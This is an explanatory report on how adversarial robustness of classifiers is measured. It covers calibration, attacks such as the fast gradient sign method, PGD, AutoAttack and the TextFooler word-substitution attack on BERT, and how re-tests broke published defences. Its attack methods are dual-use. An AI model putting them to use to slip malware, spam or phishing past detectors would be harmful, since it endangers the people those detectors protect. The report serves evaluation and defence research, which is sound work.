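# How adversarial robustness is measured in classifiers, and what resilience costs in accuracy

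## Classifiers, confidence and deliberately altered inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph "panda" or "gibbon", or a message "spam" or "not spam". Developers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it answers correctly. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep answering correctly when someone deliberately alters the inputs, often very slightly, to cause errors. A classifier can do very well on clean accuracy and very badly on robustness, so researchers measure the two separately, and they disagree about how best to measure robustness.

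### Scores, confidence and calibration

For every input, a neural-network classifier computes one number per class, the class's *logit*. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive scores that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest score, and that score is its confidence. If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier picks the first class with confidence 0.67.

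This arithmetic does not guarantee that answers at confidence 0.67 are right 67% of the time. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy in this way at every level of confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To measure miscalibration, they sort a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. They compared a small five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on the same set of pictures. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that a large network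 soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, after which training can still reduce its penalty by raising confidence.

The same researchers found a simple fix for overconfidence called temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the confidence in the example above drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so the answer and the accuracy don't change. Overconfidence also varies among neural networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some newer families of models whose calibration worsens only slowly as the data drift from their training data.

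Calibration describes average accuracy, though. If a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers at confidence 0.99, about ten are wrong. Ordinary users encounter those errors by chance, but an attacker can search for inputs that cause them or create new ones.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier answer wrongly, without changing the input's true class. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that imperceptible changes to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces earlier cases to 1988 and to attacks on simple spam filters in 2004.

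In the best-known image example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy. The network GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence. It classified the altered copy as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture.

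To choose the direction of each shift, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed how the network's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) changes as each pixel value changes, and moved every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true class and $J$ the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and his colleagues explained why it works by starting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Take 100,000 input values, weights of magnitude 0.01 and a shift of 0.007 per value. If every shift follows the sign of its weight, the total rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7, and adding 7 to one logit multiplies that class's odds relative to any other class by about 1,100. Random shifts of the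 same size mostly cancel and move the total by around 0.02. Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small shifts to add up in the same way.

This is also why testing with random noise reveals little about how a classifier withstands deliberate attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while someone searching for it may find it quickly.

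A classifier's confidence is not a reliable way to detect altered inputs. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) applied the fast gradient sign method to handwritten digits, and the classification of one image changed from "7" at confidence 0.9986 to "1" at 0.7069. A classifier that declined to answer below 0.9 would have avoided this error. The same rule applied to GoogLeNet would have rejected its correct answer of "panda" for the original image and accepted its wrong answer of "gibbon" for the altered one. The panda is not an isolated case. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

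Text is harder to attack than images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms. It first deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's score changes, to find which words matter most. Starting with those, it tries replacements that have the same part of speech and keep the sentence close to the original on an automatic measure of meaning, until the classifier changes its answer. One film review read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier reversed its verdict on whether the review was positive or negative.

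Most of the attack's effect comes from searching for which words to change. Against BERT, a widely used language model, TextFooler cut accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and his co-authors replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Hummel and colleagues tested their spam filter without a search, using only preset edits such as "netw0rk cust0mer", extra spaces and a polite closing phrase, so the fact that none of the spam messages they tried got through is weak evidence of robustness. Newer models are also vulnerable. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes natural-looking altered texts that deceive large language models doing classification, with tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

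Researchers disagree about whether such edits preserve a text's meaning. Jin and his co-authors asked people to label original and altered film reviews, and the labels agreed for 92% of them. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual word substitutions from four attacks and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a poorly chosen synonym can change a sentence's meaning and still leave a review clearly negative. The definition above requires only that the class stay the same, but when the meaning has changed, it is much harder to say that the classifier was simply wrong.

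### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers mostly measure changes to an image with one of three norms. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines them for pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

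Take a grey picture of three pixels with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), and three ways to alter it:

| Change to the three pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.05, 0, −0.12) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2 |
| (+0.10, +0.10, +0.10) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 3 |
| (0, +0.40, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

Each of the three changes is the smallest under one norm but not under the other two. A tolerance, written ε, is the largest change an evaluation allows, and it must be stated with its norm because the same number allows different changes under different norms. On a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels, an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.15 lets every pixel change by up to 0.15, so the ℓ2 distance can reach 4.2. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

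The limit ε is meant to keep the true class fixed. Strictly, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has built so that the classifier gets its class wrong, and a person would have to label every altered image to check this. Researchers usually assume instead that no change within ε alters the true class, so a computer can apply the original label to every altered copy and count the errors automatically. Measures such as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier answers correctly under every allowed change, depend on that assumption.

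The assumption that a small alteration leaves the correct label unchanged is safe for the panda at 0.007 but less safe elsewhere. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also tried to alter digits within an ℓ∞ limit so that people would read a different digit, and counted a success when more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on the new one. Their automated method succeeded for 21% of images at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while alterations made by hand succeeded for 88% at 0.4. A classifier that keeps its old answer on those images counts as robust even though the answer is now wrong, so a robustness figure at 0.4 is hard to take at face value. Both limits are large by the standards of photographs, but researchers have used them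 on handwritten digits.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A robustness figure also depends on the attacker's assumed goal, knowledge and capability. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state these assumptions, called a threat model, in every evaluation. They argue that without a threat model, nobody can test the claim that a defence works.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, someone who writes a malicious program wants the classifier to label it harmless, and gains nothing when the classifier labels a harmless program malicious.

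An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from white-box, where the attacker has the whole model with all its internal numbers, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. The fast gradient sign method is white-box because it needs the network's gradients. TextFooler is black-box and uses only the confidence scores the model returns. Carlini and his co-authors recommend white-box evaluation, citing the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Secrecy would give little protection anyway. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already reported that images built to fool one network often fool another with a different structure or different training data, so an attacker can use a substitute network to build them.

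Capability covers what the attacker may change and by how much. For images, the limit is usually expressed as a norm and a bound ε. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the altered program still does its damage. Real attackers may not think in terms of norms. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. Carlini and his co-authors accept that norm limits fit real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a classifier that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones, though withstanding small changes does not guarantee that it will withstand others.

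### Robustness and resilience

Security writing generally distinguishes robustness from resilience, but machine learning tends to mix the two. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2019 NIST draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, uses robustness to mean reliable operation across a range of conditions, including attacks, and resilience to mean adapting to disruptions and recovering from them. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 in favour of a new taxonomy. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and his co-authors call a model "resilient" when it withstands adversarial examples, which is robustness in the older sense. NIST partly keeps the distinction in its framework for managing AI risk, where it discusses robustness alongside validity, accuracy and reliability and treats "Secure and Resilient" as a separate characteristic, according to its *AI Research* overview.

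A wrong answer doesn't change a trained classifier with fixed weights, so the classifier has nothing to recover from. Recovery happens in the larger system around it, where people notice the errors and retrain the model. In this report, "resilience" means robustness to altered inputs, as it does in much of the machine-learning literature.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A toy example makes the later measures easy to compare. It has two equally likely classes, plus and minus, and each input is a single number $x$. Within each class, $x$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, and the mean is +1 for plus and −1 for minus. The classifier answers "plus" when $x$ is above zero and "minus" when it is below. Its score is the distance of $x$ from zero, and the corresponding calibrated confidence is $1/(1+e^{-8|x|})$.

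The attacker knows all this, wants any wrong answer, and can shift $x$ by up to ε in either direction. Because $x$ is a single number, a shift has the same size in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, so ε doesn't need to specify which one it uses. As assumed, the shift leaves the true class unchanged, because the class is chosen first and the original $x$ is generated from it.

Without an attacker, the classifier errs on a plus input only when $x$ falls below zero, two standard deviations below the mean. For a normal variable, this has probability 2.28%. The minus class is symmetric, so the overall clean error is also 2.28%.

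## Error rate at a fixed tolerance

In the two-class example, the error rises above its clean level as soon as the attacker may shift the inputs. With a tolerance of ε = 0.5, the classifier correctly labels a plus input at $x = 0.4$, but the attacker can move it to −0.1, where the classifier labels it "minus". The same shift works on every plus input below 0.5, and the opposite shift works on every minus input above −0.5. Robust error is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong under attack, including those it gets wrong without one.

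### The worst case, averaged over inputs

Carlini and colleagues define robustness at a fixed tolerance as an expected worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the true class of $x$, $D$ the chosen measure of size and $L$ the loss. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the maximum is 1 for any input that $f$ misclassifies under at least one allowed change. The average of this maximum over inputs is the robust error, and robust accuracy is 1 minus robust error. Leaving the input alone counts as an allowed change, so robust error is never lower than clean error. It also never decreases as ε grows.

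In the example, the worst change to a plus input is a shift of −ε, which succeeds whenever $x$ is below ε. The inputs have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so the robust error is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon - 1}{0.5}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At ε = 0.5 the cut-off lies one standard deviation below the mean, which gives 15.87%. At ε = 1 the cut-off is the mean itself and the error is 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

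The maximum in the formula is inside the average, so the attacker sees each input before choosing a change for it. If the attacker had to apply one shift of −0.5 to every input, 15.87% of the plus inputs would be misclassified but only 0.13% of the minus inputs, because the shift moves most of the minus inputs further onto the correct side. The overall error would be 8.00%, about half the robust error.

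### Attacks find only some of the failures

Finding the worst shift takes no search when an example has one input value, but a photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072. Evaluators often use an ℓ∞ tolerance of 8/255 on these pictures, which lets each value take up to 17 levels. That allows up to about $10^{3780}$ altered copies of one picture, far too many to try. Carlini and colleagues note that the worst case is usually intractable to compute exactly, and they see this as the main reason robustness is hard to measure.

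Evaluators therefore run an attack, meaning a search procedure, and count the inputs on which it succeeds. The two possible outcomes carry very different weight. A success settles the matter for that input, because the altered copy exists and anyone can check it. After a failure, either no harmful change exists or the attack missed it. Robust accuracy measured by attack is thus an upper bound on the true figure, and, as *RobustBlack* (2024) puts it, how tight the bound is depends on how strong the attack is. (Bounds from the other side need a proof, and only some classifiers allow one.)

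Suppose the evaluator tests the example classifier with a deliberately bad attack that tries one random shift per input, anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5. An input counts as failed if the classifier gets either the original or the shifted copy wrong. The evaluator finds an error of 4.9% and reports a robust accuracy of 95.1%, which is 11 percentage points above the true figure of 84.1%.

The gap can be much wider with real networks. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, list three attacks on the same defended classifier. The attack that the classifier's inventors had used gave a robust accuracy of 32.32%, a second gave 8.16%, and a third gave 0.71%.

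### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the procedure for any norm. Under ℓ∞, one step is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

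The attack starts from a random point within ε of the original picture. Each step moves every pixel value by α to raise the loss. A projection then returns any value more than ε from its original to the limit. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel value of 0.50 can rise to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and it stays there unless the gradient changes sign. After a set number of steps, from a few dozen to several thousand, the evaluator checks whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

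PGD can't fail on the two-class example, because the loss rises steadily all the way to the limit. But the loss of a deep network has many local peaks, and PGD can stop at one where the network's answer is still right.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many of PGD's failures to two design choices, one of which is the fixed step size α. The attack's result depends heavily on α, and extra steps often don't help because the loss levels off after a few.

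The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's softmax score, $p_y$. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The weight on the true class has magnitude $1 - p_y$, and the weight on each other class is that class's softmax score. When $p_y$ is close to 1, every weight is close to 0, and rounding can turn the whole gradient into zeros, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

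A classifier's gradients can vanish without the classifier being any more robust. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 20 raises the confidence in the first class from 0.67 to 0.999999998, but scaling logits this way never changes the predicted class. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients were zero at almost every pixel value. Dividing its logits by a constant, as in temperature scaling, was enough to make PGD far more effective.

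### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's repair for the step size is a version called Auto-PGD. It starts with a large step of 2ε and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found. For the loss, they propose a ratio of logit differences:

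$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the largest logit among the other classes minus the true class's logit, and the denominator is the largest logit minus the third largest. For logits 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the value is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 20 leaves it unchanged, so inflated confidence no longer makes the gradient vanish.

AutoAttack is a fixed battery of four attacks built around these repairs:

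- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries.

The first three of the four attacks use 100 steps per run, and the user has nothing to tune. An input counts as correctly answered only if all four attacks fail on it, which is stricter than reporting the result of the best single attack. For example, if two attacks each fool the classifier on 30 of 100 inputs, and 10 of those inputs are the same for both, either attack alone suggests a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they show that it is at most 50%. Mixing attacks also helps because Square Attack uses no gradients, so a defence that spoils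 gradients doesn't stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and don't claim that it finds the worst case. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it in the same way. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench covers more than 120 defences and shows each one's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate, which can be lower if someone has found a stronger attack.

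### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is meant to describe a classifier, whereas attack success rate describes one attack on one classifier. Papers compute attack success rate in incompatible ways, mainly because they use different denominators.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide by all inputs and count an input that was wrong from the start as a success with a change of size zero. On this definition the success rate is exactly 1 minus the measured robust accuracy. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, divides instead by the inputs that the classifier first answered correctly, and so does *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). With that denominator, the two measures are linked by

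$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

In the two-class example at ε = 0.5, the best possible attack has a success rate of 15.87% over all inputs and 13.91% over those first answered correctly. The difference is small because the clean error is small. With less accurate classifiers, the denominator can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented classifiers, each tested on 100 inputs:

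| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 95 | 60 |
| Correct under attack | 50 | 45 |
| Success rate over all inputs | 50% | 55% |
| Success rate over inputs first answered correctly | 47% | 25% |

A is right more often under attack. B looks almost twice as resistant in the last row, largely because it had fewer correct answers to lose. *RobustBlack* prefers that last measure because it removes the effect of clean accuracy. This suits someone comparing attacks or studying how easily answers flip, but it hides the fact that A is the better classifier for someone who has to rely on the answers.

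Published figures don't always make the denominator clear. One defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, and its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this was a percentage of the pictures classified correctly before the attack. An undefended network of the same design classifies 78.0% of unattacked pictures correctly. If the defence had left that accuracy unchanged, its accuracy under attack over all pictures would have been about 26%.

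Carlini and colleagues mention that some papers count an attack as successful whenever it changes the classifier's answer, but if the original answer was wrong, the new one may be right. Zimmermann and colleagues found this happening in a published evaluation, where the attack pushed inputs away from the class the network had predicted instead of away from the true class. The attack corrected some of the network's mistakes, which raised the measured robust accuracy.

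If an attacker aims for "gibbon" and the classifier outputs "lemur", the targeted attack counts as a failure even though the classifier is wrong. A classifier can therefore have low robust accuracy even when few targeted attacks succeed. Tramèr and colleagues observe that papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted results, while papers proposing defences tend to report untargeted ones, so each kind of paper takes on the task that is harder for it.

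### How weak attacks inflated published scores

Re-tests between 2018 and 2022 showed that many published robustness figures were too high because the attacks used to measure them were weak. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attack. Seven of them worked by denying the attacker a usable gradient. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

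Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it has no slope for an ordinary gradient attack to use. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy at an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.031 fell from a reported 50% to 0%. The inventors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

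Other defences hid the gradient with randomness. Attackers overcame this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, which cut the random resizing defence's accuracy under attack from 32.8% to 0.0%. The original attacks had been unable to find harmful changes that already existed.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious. A single-step attack shouldn't beat one with many steps, and a black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, because the attacker in each case has given up an advantage. The second symptom had already appeared in the thermometer encoding paper, where examples built on another network cut accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack only lowered it to 80%. Random sampling shouldn't find failures that a gradient attack misses, and a larger tolerance should bring more successes. With no limit on the change, every attack should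 always succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole picture.

By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack, one designed against that specific defence. In their paper on adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks. Many of the original evaluators had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one.

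One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values are kept, so the loss has small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient at any point describes only the plateau it is on. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the input, and then took 100 steps. The version with adversarial training had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%, but they measured 0.16%.

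Another of the thirteen claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples by checking how an input's logits respond to added noise. The successful attack averaged over noise here too, but it worked only when its goal was changed to imitating the logits of an ordinary picture from another class. The detection rate then dropped to 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Their conclusion is compatible with AutoAttack, an automatic attack published the same year, if AutoAttack is only a minimum test, as Croce and Hein say. It can show that a defence is broken, but someone still needs to consider how the design of a defence that passes might conceal weaknesses.

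### Planting failures to test the evaluation

Both re-tests required building a successful attack to show that an evaluation was wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a check that takes less work, in which they plant known failures in a classifier and test whether the evaluator's attack finds them.

The check keeps the network except for its last layer. For one test picture, it draws random altered copies from well inside the tolerance and others from its outer edge, then trains a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. The new classifier labels pictures "inside" or "edge", and the original picture belongs to "inside", so every edge copy is an adversarial example known to lie within the tolerance. The evaluator runs the original attack on the new classifier, repeats the procedure for many pictures, and records how often the attack finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues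 set the pass mark at 95%. They also run a random search with about as many tries, because a test that random guessing can pass can't show whether the attack is effective.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed a test of whether their attacks could find planted failures. In one of them, the attack found the planted failures only 4% of the time because a bug let part of the network's internal normalisation keep changing during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted failure. It also reduced the robust accuracy of the defence, which nobody had broken before, from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

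Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack corrected the classifier's mistakes, a flaw that can't appear on a test classifier that starts with every answer right. In the other, the planted failures were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. The check also cast doubt on some attacks that had already broken defences. For two defences, an improved attack from AutoAttack's collection had drastically lowered the measured robustness but still missed too many planted failures, so the true robust accuracy may be even lower.

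Researchers have kept finding inflated scores. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of recent work, describes how TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings. It also describes flawed gradient calculations that inflated the scores of defences that use a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) to clean the input before classifying it.

### Comparing the attacks themselves

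More recent work on which attack an evaluator should use has found that even the choice of software matters. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the AttackBench comparison of 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on nine networks. Each implementation was allowed 2,000 passes through the network per input. It scored high if the changes it found were nearly as small as the smallest found by any of the 102, and 100% if they matched.

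The same attack could score very differently depending on who programmed it, so an evaluator who installed the wrong package could overstate a classifier's robust accuracy. Auto-PGD, under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its inventors' code and 26% in the widely used library ART. The library restarted the attack from five random points instead of one and so used up its budget too early. The inventors' code wasn't always better. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their version scored 39.1% under ℓ∞ and another library's version scored 97%, apparently because the two used different losses by default. One implementation of a different attack fooled fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 inputs even with no limit on the size of the change, which is the last of the symptoms Athalye and colleagues listed.

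No single attack reached 100%, which is an argument for using a battery of attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build such batteries automatically. Their procedure starts from a pool of attacks and repeatedly adds whichever attack, or extra running time for an attack, brings the largest improvement per pass through the network, until it reaches a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per input. They chose the batteries on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others.

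At AutoAttack's usual tolerances, the new battery with its largest budget found a robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's for 29 of the 30 defences under ℓ2, 20 under ℓ1 and 13 under ℓ∞. The largest correction was under ℓ2, where one ImageNet classifier's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞ the two batteries never differed by more than a percentage point, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average on the 13 defences held back for checking. Because the two batteries are built differently, their close agreement is fair evidence that the ℓ∞ figures for these defences are near the limit of what current gradient attacks can find.

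That evidence doesn't extend to defences that hide their gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks and can't evaluate such defences faithfully. Evaluators still need a gradient-free attack for these defences, such as Square Attack, and preferably one designed for the specific defence.

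## The smallest change that flips an answer, and the curve it gives

Robust accuracy fixes the size of the change and counts the inputs that fail. An evaluator can instead fix the failure and measure the change it takes. The minimum change of an input $x$ with true class $y$ is the size of the smallest alteration that makes the classifier $f$ answer wrongly:

$$\rho(x, y) = \min\{\, D(x, x') : f(x') \neq y \,\}$$

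As before, $D$ is the chosen measure of size. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has a minimum change of zero. In the two-class example, a plus input at $x = 0.4$ has a minimum change of 0.4, and one at $x = -0.3$ has a minimum change of 0.

Evaluators usually summarise a test set by the median or mean smallest change. In the example, the median is 1, because half of the plus inputs lie below 1 and the minus class mirrors them. The mean is about 1.004, slightly above the plus inputs' average of exactly 1, because misclassified inputs count as zero instead of as negative numbers.

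The mean minimum change can be infinite. If half of the inputs are labelled "plus", a classifier that always answers "plus" is right on that half, and no change to those inputs can make it wrong. A milder problem arises when an attack finds no adversarial example for some inputs, because those inputs have no value to average. The median can still be computed as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs.

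### Measuring the minimum change

For a linear two-class classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$, the minimum change in the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance to the boundary, $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert_2$. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends this formula to deep networks. The attack treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the answer changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to each other class's boundary and moves toward the nearest. It is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, so, like any attack, it gives an upper bound on that change.

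The summary measure divides the size of each change by the ℓ2 norm of the image and averages the results. For GoogLeNet it came to 0.0019, so the average change was about 0.2% of the image's norm. Dividing by the norm helps when comparing images of different dimensions. It also makes the same change count double on an image whose pixel values are half as large.

The fast gradient sign method, a cruder attack, reversed one of DeepFool's rankings. DeepFool gave 0.0027 for CaffeNet, another network for ImageNet photographs, ranking it as more robust than GoogLeNet. The fast gradient sign method gave 0.035 for CaffeNet and 0.047 for GoogLeNet. DeepFool's changes were more than ten times smaller, so its ranking is more believable.

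In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) measured adversarial frequency and adversarial severity. Frequency is the share of inputs whose minimum change is at most ε. Severity is the average minimum change over those inputs only, so a smaller figure is worse. They left out the other inputs because they didn't care how far an input's minimum change exceeds ε. They set ε to 20 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale under ℓ∞. LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, had a frequency of 7.15% and a severity of 12.4. A larger network for CIFAR-10 did worse on both measures, with a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82.

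Severity is hard to interpret without frequency. When Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet on adversarial examples they had found, its frequency improved to 5.03%, but its severity worsened from 12.4 to 11.7 (lower is worse). This can happen when retraining mostly repairs inputs that failed close to the limit, because the remaining failures take a smaller change to flip, on average.

The meaning of "severity" has also changed. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) defines it as the average minimum change over all inputs, with no ε. In the two-class example at ε = 0.5, the original definition gives about 0.29 and the later one about 1.0.

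The greatest possible distance between two inputs is a simple check on any reported minimum change. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies a bird classifier that scores 312 attributes, such as beak shape, between 0 and 1 and picks a species from the scores. The paper reports that, with a new training method, the smallest change to the scores that flips the answer rose from 0.46 to over 4,200. But two sets of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can't be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart in the ℓ2 norm. The retrained classifier still told species apart almost as well as before, so for every bird, some set of scores within 17.7 of its own gets a different answer, and the minimum change can't be 4,200.

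### The robustness curve

Robust accuracy at tolerance ε is the share of inputs that a classifier answers correctly under every change up to size ε. These are the inputs whose minimum change is larger than ε, so an evaluator who knows every input's minimum change can calculate robust accuracy at any tolerance and plot it as a curve.

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed such plots as a replacement for measurements at a single ε. Their robustness curve shows robust error, so it starts at the clean error and rises. They also define a margin curve, which counts any change of answer, even if the original answer was wrong, and so starts at zero. DeepFool's average and the two measures of Bastani and colleagues follow the margin convention. For an accurate classifier, the choice of convention matters little, and using the margin convention in the two-class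 example raises the mean only from 1.004 to 1.008. It matters greatly for the classifier that always answers "plus", which has a perfect margin curve because its answer never changes.

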